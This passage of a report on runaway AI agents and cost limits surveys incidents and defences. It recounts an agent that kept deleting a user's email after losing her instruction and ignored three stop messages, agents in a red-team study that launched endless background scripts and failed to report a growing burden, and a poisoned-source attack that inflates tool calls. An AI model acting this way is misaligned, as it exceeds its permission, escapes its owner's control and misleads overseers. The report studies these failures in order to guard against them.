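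Developers often fixed reported faults quickly, in several cases on the same day, but one smolagents issue stayed open for more than 13 months. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is not very surprising, because an overrun that a limit prevented would rarely lead to a bug report.

### What the catalogue cannot show

Khan's catalogue gives no overrun rate because, as he says, nobody knows how many agent runs stayed within budget. He chose the projects partly because they had reported overruns or offered cost controls, so it is unsurprising that he found overruns in them. He also searched only English-language projects and left out closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent, whose users cannot report faults in a public tracker of this kind.

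Comparisons between projects or years are also unreliable. LangChain and its sister projects account for 33 entries and Mastra for 17, but a busy tracker will contain more reports of every kind. Entries rose from 18 for 2023 to 52 for 2025, but the number of agents in use also grew.

To check whether his search words had produced the pattern, Khan drew a second sample. He collected 3,461 issues from 20 popular projects found by searching GitHub for "LLM agent", without requiring any sign of cost problems. He examined 186 of the issues more closely and found 63 possible cases in 12 of the projects. The match with the earlier figure of 63 is a coincidence. The main mechanisms appeared again, along with a new one in which rate limits increased the cost.

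The second sample makes it less likely that overruns are limited to the first 21 projects, but it is still weak evidence of how common they are. Only one person coded it, and for about 38 of the 63 cases he had only the title and first comment. Khan also reports that the original search words would have found 61 of the 63 cases, or 97%, but that figure does not cover the 3,275 issues he did not examine closely, some of which may describe overruns in other words. The figure of 12 projects out of 20 also does not measure how often overruns happen, because a project with one complaint and a million successful runs counts the same as a small project with a hundred complaints.

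Cognizant's survey report *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) found that 97% of organizations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity. This figure is almost meaningless as a measure of runaway agents, because it would include sessions that went only slightly over. The share whose budget or operations suffered materially, 36%, is more useful. Only 32% had an automatic stop for loops and retries, the least common safeguard in the survey. Managers reported these figures themselves, and Cognizant is a consultancy with an interest in selling help with the problem.

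### Agents that kept answering each other

*Agents of Chaos* comes closer to watching the behaviour directly. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Dong and Lu tested, and each had its own virtual machine. In one case study, a researcher who did not own the agents tried four times to start a loop:

- The researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.
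- The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would cause a change. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing this for ten files, Ash listed the waste it would cause, but left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.
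- Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux took its own earlier messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code to compare the two. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
- The researcher told both agents to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They were still doing so at least nine days later. Along the way they designed a protocol for working together, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

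The last exchange had used about 60,000 tokens when the researchers wrote their paper. Even at $75 per million, the output price of GPT-6 Astra for long prompts, that would cost only $4.50. But the token count may leave out the history that an agent rereads with each message. Dong and Lu measured between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens for a single ordinary request to an OpenClaw agent, so a count that included this history should be far higher than 60,000 after nine days of conversation.

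The background scripts are more worrying than the endless conversation the researcher had explicitly asked for, because nobody had asked for scripts that would run forever.

An earlier incident had given the researchers the idea. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. The log showed that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Without it, the incident could easily have been reported as another accidental loop, because a busy conversation and a runaway one looked the same from the outside.

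In a separate case study, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. The agents kept a growing file about her, and the email server stopped working after roughly 100 megabytes. Each agent's machine had 20 gigabytes of storage, so a tester who monitored only that disk would have missed the problem. The agent did not tell its owner about the growing burden.

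These single trials show that such failures can happen in working agents, but not how often. Most of the agents' actions began with a human request. OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, which may have stopped some processes that would otherwise have continued.

### An instruction lost in a full inbox

The best-documented case of compaction in actual use involves Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. In February 2026, she connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox, according to Goldman (2026) in Fortune.

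Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the agent's program compacted the conversation. She wrote afterwards, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The software developer Simon Willison reproduced her explanation and a description of her screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and in the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It kept running commands, and the code included a comment about continuing the loop until everything old was gone. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

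The extent of the damage and its cause are both unclear. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. Yue blamed compaction, though she had some doubts. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one. Her explanation is still plausible, because agents in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which used almost the same task, deleted emails only after compaction.

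The test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so the problem didn't appear there. A tester could have found it by filling the test inbox with as many messages as the real account. Sending a stop message in the middle of a long run would also have been a useful test. A typed message is only more text for the model, and the agent continued after three of them but stopped when the program was shut down.

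### Bills from unattended agents

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, describes a loop he experienced himself in *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026). After a glitch erased his chats in the desktop app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, he reinstalled the app, asked it to revive an ambitious project, and travelled to Europe for two weeks. The agent reviewed the same data over and over on a computer at home, which he rarely checked because his connection was poor.

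His account automatically bought more credit in $5 top-ups, on some days more than 20 times, and he had never set a limit on them. The almost 100 top-ups came to just under $500, and OpenAI gave him no refund. When he asked Codex what had happened, it replied that the agent had taken the prompt "too literally". This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation that is wrong. The repeated charges are much better evidence that something kept running.

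Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* describes a similar bill that may not have involved a loop. It reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 on a weekend of coding with Claude. He does not face the internal spending limits that apply to many of his staff. Jenkins blames agents that drifted from the task and users who encourage them to keep exploring. His account topped up automatically in steps of $1,000, so the sum may reflect the size of one top-up more than what the agent had used by dinner.

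In both cases, automatic top-up removed the hard cap that a prepaid balance would have placed on spending. Small top-ups at least produced many separate charges for Albergotti to notice, whereas a single $1,000 charge alerts the user only once, after the money is gone.

A code change can also remove a limit, without any mistake by a model. At Discourse, which makes open-source forum software, a background job prepares posts for AI-assisted search and should stop after a set number. In December 2024, a developer explained that his change from the week before had removed this stop. The new function used the limit only to set the size of each batch, so the job carried on with the next batch. The developer fixed the fault, but it shows why a limit needs a test that runs after every change to the surrounding code.

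### Accidents and attacks

Khan describes the 63 overruns in his catalogue as benign, meaning that they were accidents rather than attacks. The cases of Yue, Albergotti, Jenkins and Discourse were also accidents, though Jenkins's involved poor supervision more than a loop. The long conversation in *Agents of Chaos* was deliberate, but it took place in a study whose participants had permission to cause trouble.

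Accidents clearly dominate the public record of runaway agents, but their true share may be smaller. None of Khan's labels covers intent, so his coders could not mark an attack. Someone who suspects an attack is also more likely to contact the model provider, or to keep quiet, than to file a bug report with the makers of a framework. Since hostile and harmless tools can produce the same log, a few of the reported accidents could be unrecognized attacks.

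Attacks on agents have mostly been demonstrations. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes one from September 2026, in which the security company Forcepoint gave a research assistant a poisoned source that kept suggesting related topics. Without a call budget or a recursion limit, the assistant made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With limits, it stopped after one call, at a simulated cost of 2 cents. The researchers chose both the price per call and the 500-call maximum, so the $10 mostly reflects their assumptions. Forcepoint said it had not yet seen this kind of attack outside a demonstration.

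Companies do complain about one form of deliberate abuse, the copying of their models, which needs no loop or recursive input. According to SC Media, Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of sending Claude excessive numbers of queries to train their own models on the answers.

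## How limits are chosen, and how they fared in trials

Albergotti's agent could keep buying credit because he had never limited the top-ups. Discourse had a limit, but it stopped working after a code change. An operator therefore has to put limits in the right places, choose values that ordinary work doesn't reach, and make sure the program enforces them.

### Where each limit goes

Each limit counts only one thing, so an application needs several.

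| Place | Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Input size | Tokens read in one call | Many calls of the permitted size |
| Request | Output cap | Tokens written in one call | Automatic continuation |
| Request | Reasoning budget | Hidden reasoning in one call | The number of calls |
| Run | Step limit | Model calls and tool calls | The size and price of each call |
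| Run | Delegation depth | Levels of sub-agents | Many sub-agents on one level |
| Run | Token or money budget | Total consumption of all agents in the run | Slow loops that use few tokens |
| Run | Wall-clock time | Duration | Fast spending by parallel agents |
| Run | Repeated-call check | Identical calls | Calls that differ slightly |
| Session | History size | The stored conversation | New sessions, and instructions lost when the program shortens the history |
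| Account | Rate limit | Requests per minute | Expensive requests |
| Account | Spending cap | The whole bill | One run that uses up everyone's budget |
| Host | Memory and disk quotas | RAM and storage per task or user | Charges for model calls |
| Host | Parser depth | Levels of nesting in a file | Many entries on one level |

Only the account's spending cap limits the total bill, but it works poorly as the first limit because one runaway run can use up the month's money and cut off service for every other user. A budget for each run confines the damage to that run.

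Zhang, Xia and colleagues propose an order of authority for setting limits, in which the model provider enforces the overall limit on an account and the operator divides it among applications. Developers define what counts as progress on a task, and users may set tighter limits on their own tasks. The tightest limit applies, and nobody can raise a limit that someone above them has set. The agent belongs at the bottom of this order, because an agent that can edit the settings file containing its own step limit can raise that limit.

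Khan points out that a provider's own caps are the hardest to bypass, because they run on the provider's servers. But they can't divide a budget among the agents in one session or cover several providers. An application that runs on many servers also needs a shared quota service, since a counter in one process doesn't count what the others use.

Agent frameworks offer some run limits as settings. LangGraph has a recursion limit, CrewAI a maximum number of iterations, and AutoGen a maximum number of turns. All three count steps, not tokens or money. Framework developers choose the defaults without knowing an application's tasks, tools or prices, so a team should set these values explicitly. Explicit values also protect the application if a new version changes a default.

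### Choosing values from ordinary runs

Usage records from baseline tests or live use show how many calls and tokens ordinary work needs. Suppose 99% of an agent's successful runs take at most 22 calls. A limit of 30 calls would allow all of those runs. But if the agent starts with 1,000 tokens and adds 2,000 with each call, a 30-call run reads 900,000 tokens, which cost $3.60 at $4 per million without caching. The agent therefore needs a token budget too. A 22-call run reads 484,000 tokens, so a budget of 600,000 would allow it and stop a longer run after 24 calls.

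The step limit remains useful because tool results vary in size. With the same opening prompt, the two limits work out as follows.

| Tokens added per step | Tokens read in 30 calls | Calls that fit in 600,000 tokens | Limit that takes effect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73,500 | 100 | Step limit |
| 2,000 | 900,000 | 24 | Token budget |
| 20,000 | 8,730,000 | 8 | Token budget |

With only the step limit, the agent in the last row could spend about $35 on input.

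A sample of 100 runs is too small to find the 99% point reliably, because it has a 37% chance of containing none of the most demanding 1%. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The team should also check the longest runs individually before using them. If some were loops that happened to end, including them would raise the limit enough to allow similar loops.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, turn this into a formal procedure for agents that work through a list of sub-tasks. They reserve the worst-case number of tokens before each call and return the unused part afterwards, so a sub-task can need a larger budget than it consumes. Suppose it takes three calls that each use 5,000 tokens, but the program reserves 20,000 for each. Before the third call, the agent has used 10,000 and must reserve 20,000 more. It needs a budget of 30,000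 to use 15,000. In general, if call j reserves q(j) tokens and uses c(j), the budget that a sub-task needs is

Y = max{ c(1) + … + c(m), the largest value of c(1) + … + c(j − 1) + q(j) },

where m is the number of calls.

For each training task, Chen and colleagues take the highest Y of any sub-task, then find the value that covers 95% of the tasks. To correct this estimate, they divide the tasks into five groups, predict each group's needs from the other four, and measure how far the predictions fall short. The correction is large enough to cover about 95% of the shortfalls. They then add a 2% margin and never set the budget below the amount reserved for the first call.

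This is more careful than picking a round number, but every sub-task in a given field gets the same estimate, so simple ones get far more than they need. The procedure also requires at least 19 training tasks, and it is unclear how Chen and colleagues applied it to their smallest field, which had three. A failed training task counts as an infinite shortfall, so the procedure gives no estimate if more than about 5% of the training tasks fail. In the banking field, however, one of their agents completed only 45% of the test tasks without the new limits. They may have used a different rule for failed training runs, but they don't describe one.

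### Checking before the call

A well-chosen limit can still fail if the program checks it too late. Suppose a run has a budget of $1.00 and has spent $0.95, and the next call could cost up to $0.20. A program that adds up costs only after each call will make the call and may end at $1.15, while one that reserves the $0.20 in advance will refuse it.

Khan compared the two approaches on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a budget of 2 cents. His own tool, a Rust library that reserves money before each call, stayed within the budget in all 30 runs, while five alternatives exceeded it every time. But he set the model to vary its output as little as possible, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and amount to little more than one observation. In a separate test with more varied output, his tool also stayed within budget in all 160 runs.

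Three of the five alternatives had little chance of enforcing a budget in cents because they limited steps, not spending. They were LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which Khan set to 20, 5 and 4 steps for the trial. He included them because developers often use step limits to control spending. The other two counted money, but only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. This is usually a small problem for a single agent, but it becomes serious when one call is very expensive (a call to GPT-6 Astra can cost up to $28) or when hundreds of agents exceed their budgets at once.

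Zhang, Xia and colleagues had a similar result with a 10-cent spending limit that took effect only after the call that crossed it. When they turned off another limit that normally stopped attacks earlier, one session reached 15 cents.

### One budget for all the agents

Sub-agents that run at the same time can exceed a shared budget even if each one checks it first. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and each made one call that cost 23. In all 30 runs of the faulty version, all three checked the counter before any had recorded its spending, so each found the full 60 units available and together they spent 69.

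The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the counter and reserve its share. With a lock, the total stayed within budget in all 30 runs. Khan's library also prevented the fault, because the Rust compiler rejects a program that copies a budget or spends it twice. A correctly written counter gives the same protection, so the library's advantage is that a developer can't forget the precaution. In tests with a single agent, four lines of Python did as well as the library.

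A spending limit can block work that the budget would have covered. Each sub-agent in this trial had to reserve 31 units for a call that used 23. With a budget of 60 units, the locked version ran only one of the three sub-agents, because two reservations would have come to 62, even though two calls would have used only 46. When Khan split the budget into three shares of 20, each share was too small for a reservation and none of the sub-agents ran. With a budget of 100 units, all three ran.

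Over-reservation can be much greater than this. Khan's default method reserved 4 to 6 times what calls cost. A version that learned from earlier calls brought the median down to 2.1 times. Counting the tokens exactly before each call brought it close to 1, but added about one to two seconds per call. An agent that makes one call at a time loses little, because the unused part of each reservation is returned after the call. With a budget of $1.00, calls that cost 1 cent and reservations of 5 cents, it can make 96 calls. But only 20 such calls could start at once, and with a budget of 4 cents, none could start.

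In a small live trial, Khan connected his library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and set a cap of 5 cents. A single agent completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18. It spent 4.04 cents, and the remainder was too small to cover the next reservation. Four sub-agents sharing the same cap also stayed within it, but their calls were split unevenly (11, 4, 6 and 2), depending on which agent requested money first. Reserving a minimum for each agent would be fairer, though some of that money might sit idle while another agent needs it.

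Reasoning models can break the guarantee. Khan calculates the largest possible output from the output cap, but he warns that some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the cap does not cover, which makes the reservation too small. The calculation should still work where the provider counts reasoning towards the cap, so a team has to check how its provider bills. For these models, Khan recommends the provider's own reasoning controls as the main limit, with a budget in the program as a backup.

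### Retries and stopping

A retry has to count against the original budget. In the packing-list example, a gateway's retry started a new count and doubled the number of calls. Chen and colleagues avoid this by tying each budget to the sub-task, so restarting the agent, changing its plan or renaming the sub-task does not produce a new budget.

If a user closes the window while a model is writing, the provider may still charge for the text generated so far, but the message that reports the usage may never arrive. A program that treats the cancelled call as free will then undercount its spending. It is safer to keep the full reservation until the provider confirms the real cost.

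A model used as a safety check needs its own limit too, because its calls also cost money and can repeat without end.

Developers also have to decide what happens when a limit takes effect. An agent that stops halfway through moving files may leave copies in two places, so it should stop between actions wherever possible. The program should save the partial result, name the limit that ended the run, and shut down any background processes the agent started. If the final message needs a model call, the program has to reserve part of the budget for it. If the user chooses to continue, the program should add a fixed amount to the limit without resetting the counter. Resetting every counter would let a user turn a limited run into an unlimited one by repeatedly choosing to continue.

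### Shortening the history

An agent can also do more work within the same budget if each call uses less of it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested this by varying how much of the earlier tool results an agent kept. One version kept everything. Another kept only the latest result and left a marker in place of each older one. The third replaced old results with short lists of facts, which ordinary code extracted without another model call. They ran each version on two sets of 12 tasks with models from two providers, Groq and Mistral, for 144 sessions in all.

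In the first set, every new result repeated the facts from the earlier ones, so the agent no longer needed the old text. Keeping everything cost 21.2% to 35.9% more than the other two methods. In the second set, each step revealed a different fact that the agent needed at the end. Agents with the fact lists completed 10 of 12 tasks with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. Agents using deletion completed only 2 of 12 with either provider.

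The median saving was only about a hundredth of a cent per session because the tasks were short. Savings should grow with longer tasks, which resend more history. The success of the fact lists is harder to generalize than the savings. The researchers' code could extract the right facts because the results had a known structure. A model would have to summarize a page of ordinary prose, and the compaction experiments show that such summaries easily lose a user's instructions.

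### A step limit that stopped every long task

A shorter history doesn't limit the number of calls, so Zhang, Xia and colleagues combined it with four kinds of limit. They tested three sets of values for these limits.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth of the prompt from one call to the next, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
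| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth limit has a second condition, for agents that start with a short prompt. At the moderate setting, it stops a run if the prompt grows in one step by more than 2,000 tokens and by more than three times the length of the first prompt.

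The researchers applied these limits to records of 41 multi-turn attacks. All three sets of values would have stopped every attack. In a live test, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call, and a provider's limit on message size had already ended the other two. The calculations for each decision took a few millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave such checks out.

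The growth limit usually took effect first, often on the second turn. Without it, five of six sample attacks spent 4 to 15 times as much before another limit stopped them. The moderate growth limit seemed to cause few false alarms, stopping only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, but these runs averaged just over three turns. A coding agent that opens one long file could easily add more than 10,000 tokens in one step, so the moderate limit suits only agents whose tools return short results.

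The step limit showed the same weakness much more clearly. When the researchers tested the moderate values on 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, the limit of five consecutive tool turns stopped all of them at the sixth turn. This problem had not appeared in the short harmless runs.

They then changed the step limit so that it applied only when the stored text was also growing abnormally. The new version interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. Because the researchers developed the new rule on these same workflows, its true interruption rate is probably higher than zero. The 10-cent spending limit still stopped seven of the 60 before they finished.

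### Spending tied to progress

To reduce these interruptions, Zhang, Xia and colleagues raised an agent's spending limit as it made progress. Each task had ten milestones. The limit started at 10 cents and rose to 13 cents after the seventh milestone and 16 cents after the tenth, which left money for the final answer. A separate program verified the milestones, so neither the agent nor a hostile tool could raise the limit just by claiming success.

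They compared this with a fixed limit of 10 cents on 24 workflows, using Mistral Small 4 and turning off the other limits.

| | Fixed limit | Limit tied to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks stopped early by the limit | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Cost per completed task | $0.183 | $0.123 |

The last row shows the total cost of all 24 sessions divided by the number of tasks completed. The fixed limit saved money on each session, but each completed task cost about 50% more because the operator also paid for the incomplete ones.

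The trial doesn't show that the milestones caused the difference, because the second group could also spend up to 60% more and no group had a fixed limit of 16 cents. With such a limit, agents might have completed just as many harmless tasks. Milestones should help mainly under attack, when an agent that makes no progress would stop at 10 cents instead of 16, but this comparison included no attacks.

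The fixed limit was also very close to what the tasks needed, so small changes in price affected how many the agent completed. The fixed-limit agent completed 9 of 12 tasks when it ran second and could reuse text that the first session had left in the prompt cache, but only 4 of 12 when it ran first. If a team chose the limit while the cache was in use, the agent could fail after a night without traffic, once the cached text had expired.

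These 24 tasks were longer than any of the harmless sessions priced in DoW-Bench. Those sessions cost at most 2.5 cents, so this limit would have looked generous if judged by them alone.

### Budgets and recovery for each sub-task

Chen and colleagues also gave the agent a second chance after a limit had stopped it. Before a run, a trusted program called the Host divides the task into sub-tasks and fixes their order. The agent can plan freely within a sub-task but cannot add new ones. When the agent finishes a sub-task, the Host checks the real business records, for example to see whether a refund exists, before it releases the budget for the next one. The Host passes on only a short list of facts, not the whole conversation.

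Every model call goes through a gateway, which reserves tokens, makes the call, records the real usage, and checks the result before the agent receives it. Calls for planning or recovery also count. At any moment, the tokens spent, reserved, assigned to sub-tasks, still unassigned and set aside for recovery add up to the cap for the run. The gateway has several other limits:

- The model can write at most 16,000 or 32,000 tokens per call, depending on the model.
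- A run can have at most 100 steps, 100 model calls and 400 tool calls.
- Each tool call must finish within 120 seconds, and the whole run within 35 minutes.

If a sub-task runs out of tokens or starts repeating itself, the Host stops it. The Host can then start a fresh conversation containing only verified facts, without the tool results that may have caused the problem. Recovery draws on a separate pool that holds 10% of the run's tokens. The Host can attempt recovery at most three times per run, and nothing refills the pool, so an attacker can't gain extra tokens by causing failures.

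Chen and colleagues tested this on 127 customer-service and similar tasks from τ²-bench, a public benchmark, using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent had the same task plan, step limit and overall deadline, but no sub-task budgets, gateway or recovery. The table shows Qwen's average token use under each attack at its highest intensity.

| Condition | Comparison agent | Protected agent | Change in tasks completed |
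|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | None (76% for both) |
| Up to four extra messages of 128 kilobytes | 274,700 | 212,800 | From 57% to 43% |
| One tool result with 512 kilobytes of extra text | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 percentage points lower |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | From 43% to 48% |

Without an attack, the protection had almost no downside overall. DeepSeek completed slightly more tasks with it (86% instead of 83%) and used 1.4% fewer tokens. Results varied by field. Qwen used 9% more tokens on telecom tasks and 20% fewer on banking tasks.

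The protection worked best against the oversized tool result, where it cut Qwen's token use by 77% and DeepSeek's by about 74%. A plain limit on the size of tool results would be far simpler and might have achieved much of this reduction, but Chen and colleagues did not test one by itself.

When given the extra messages, the protected agent used 23% fewer tokens but finished fewer tasks, so it used about 495,000 tokens per completed task, compared with 482,000 for the comparison agent. The false errors were too mild to test a runaway loop, because there were at most four per task and they raised the comparison agent's token use by only 22%. A tool that fails every time would be a harder test.

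The protected Qwen agent completed far more tasks with recovery than without it. Averaged over all intensities, it completed 58% of tasks during the extra-message attack, 64% with oversized results and 55% with false errors, compared with 21%, 23% and 31% without recovery. Recovery used less than 40% of the tokens set aside for it, so the improvement didn't require a large reserve. This is good evidence that a limit that simply ends the run can harm users more than the attack does.

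The design needs a reliable way to tell when a sub-task is complete. A company can confirm a refund by checking its database, but it has no similar record of whether a literature review is finished. Chen and colleagues do not publish the total token caps they used, so it is hard to judge how strict the limits were.

### Strict caps and unfinished work

The best argument for a strict cap is that operators often can't tell a runaway agent from one making progress on a long task, and a cap works without that judgment. If the cap stops a user's task, the user can usually ask to continue. That interruption is reasonable for a free service open to strangers, because thousands of people can start runs at the same time and the operator earns nothing from them.

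The best argument against a strict cap is that the operator also pays for unfinished work. The 10-cent cap reduced the average bill but raised the cost of each completed task. A strict cap can also help an attacker trying to disrupt the service. Zhang, Xia and colleagues point out that a hostile tool can use up the budget with useless text, so that the agent stops before it finishes. The attack then costs the victim less money, but the user still gets no answer.

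Whether a higher cap is worthwhile depends on how much the tasks are worth and how often loops occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $2 cap stops 1% of legitimate runs, that a $5 cap would let them all finish, and that one run in a thousand is a loop that always reaches the cap. For every 1,000 runs, the higher cap lets ten more legitimate tasks finish. It adds at most $30 for those tasks and $3 for the loop, so it is worthwhile if a finished task is worth more than about $3.30. If an attack turned 5% of runs into loops, the extra cost would be up to $180, and a finished task would have to be worth about $18.

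For most paid work, this favours a fairly generous cap on each run, as long as a hard cap on the account limits the total. A stricter cap on each run makes more sense when attacks are common or tasks are worth little. In either case, pausing to ask the user is better than ending the run, if someone is there to answer. An agent working overnight has nobody to ask, so it should save its work and wait.
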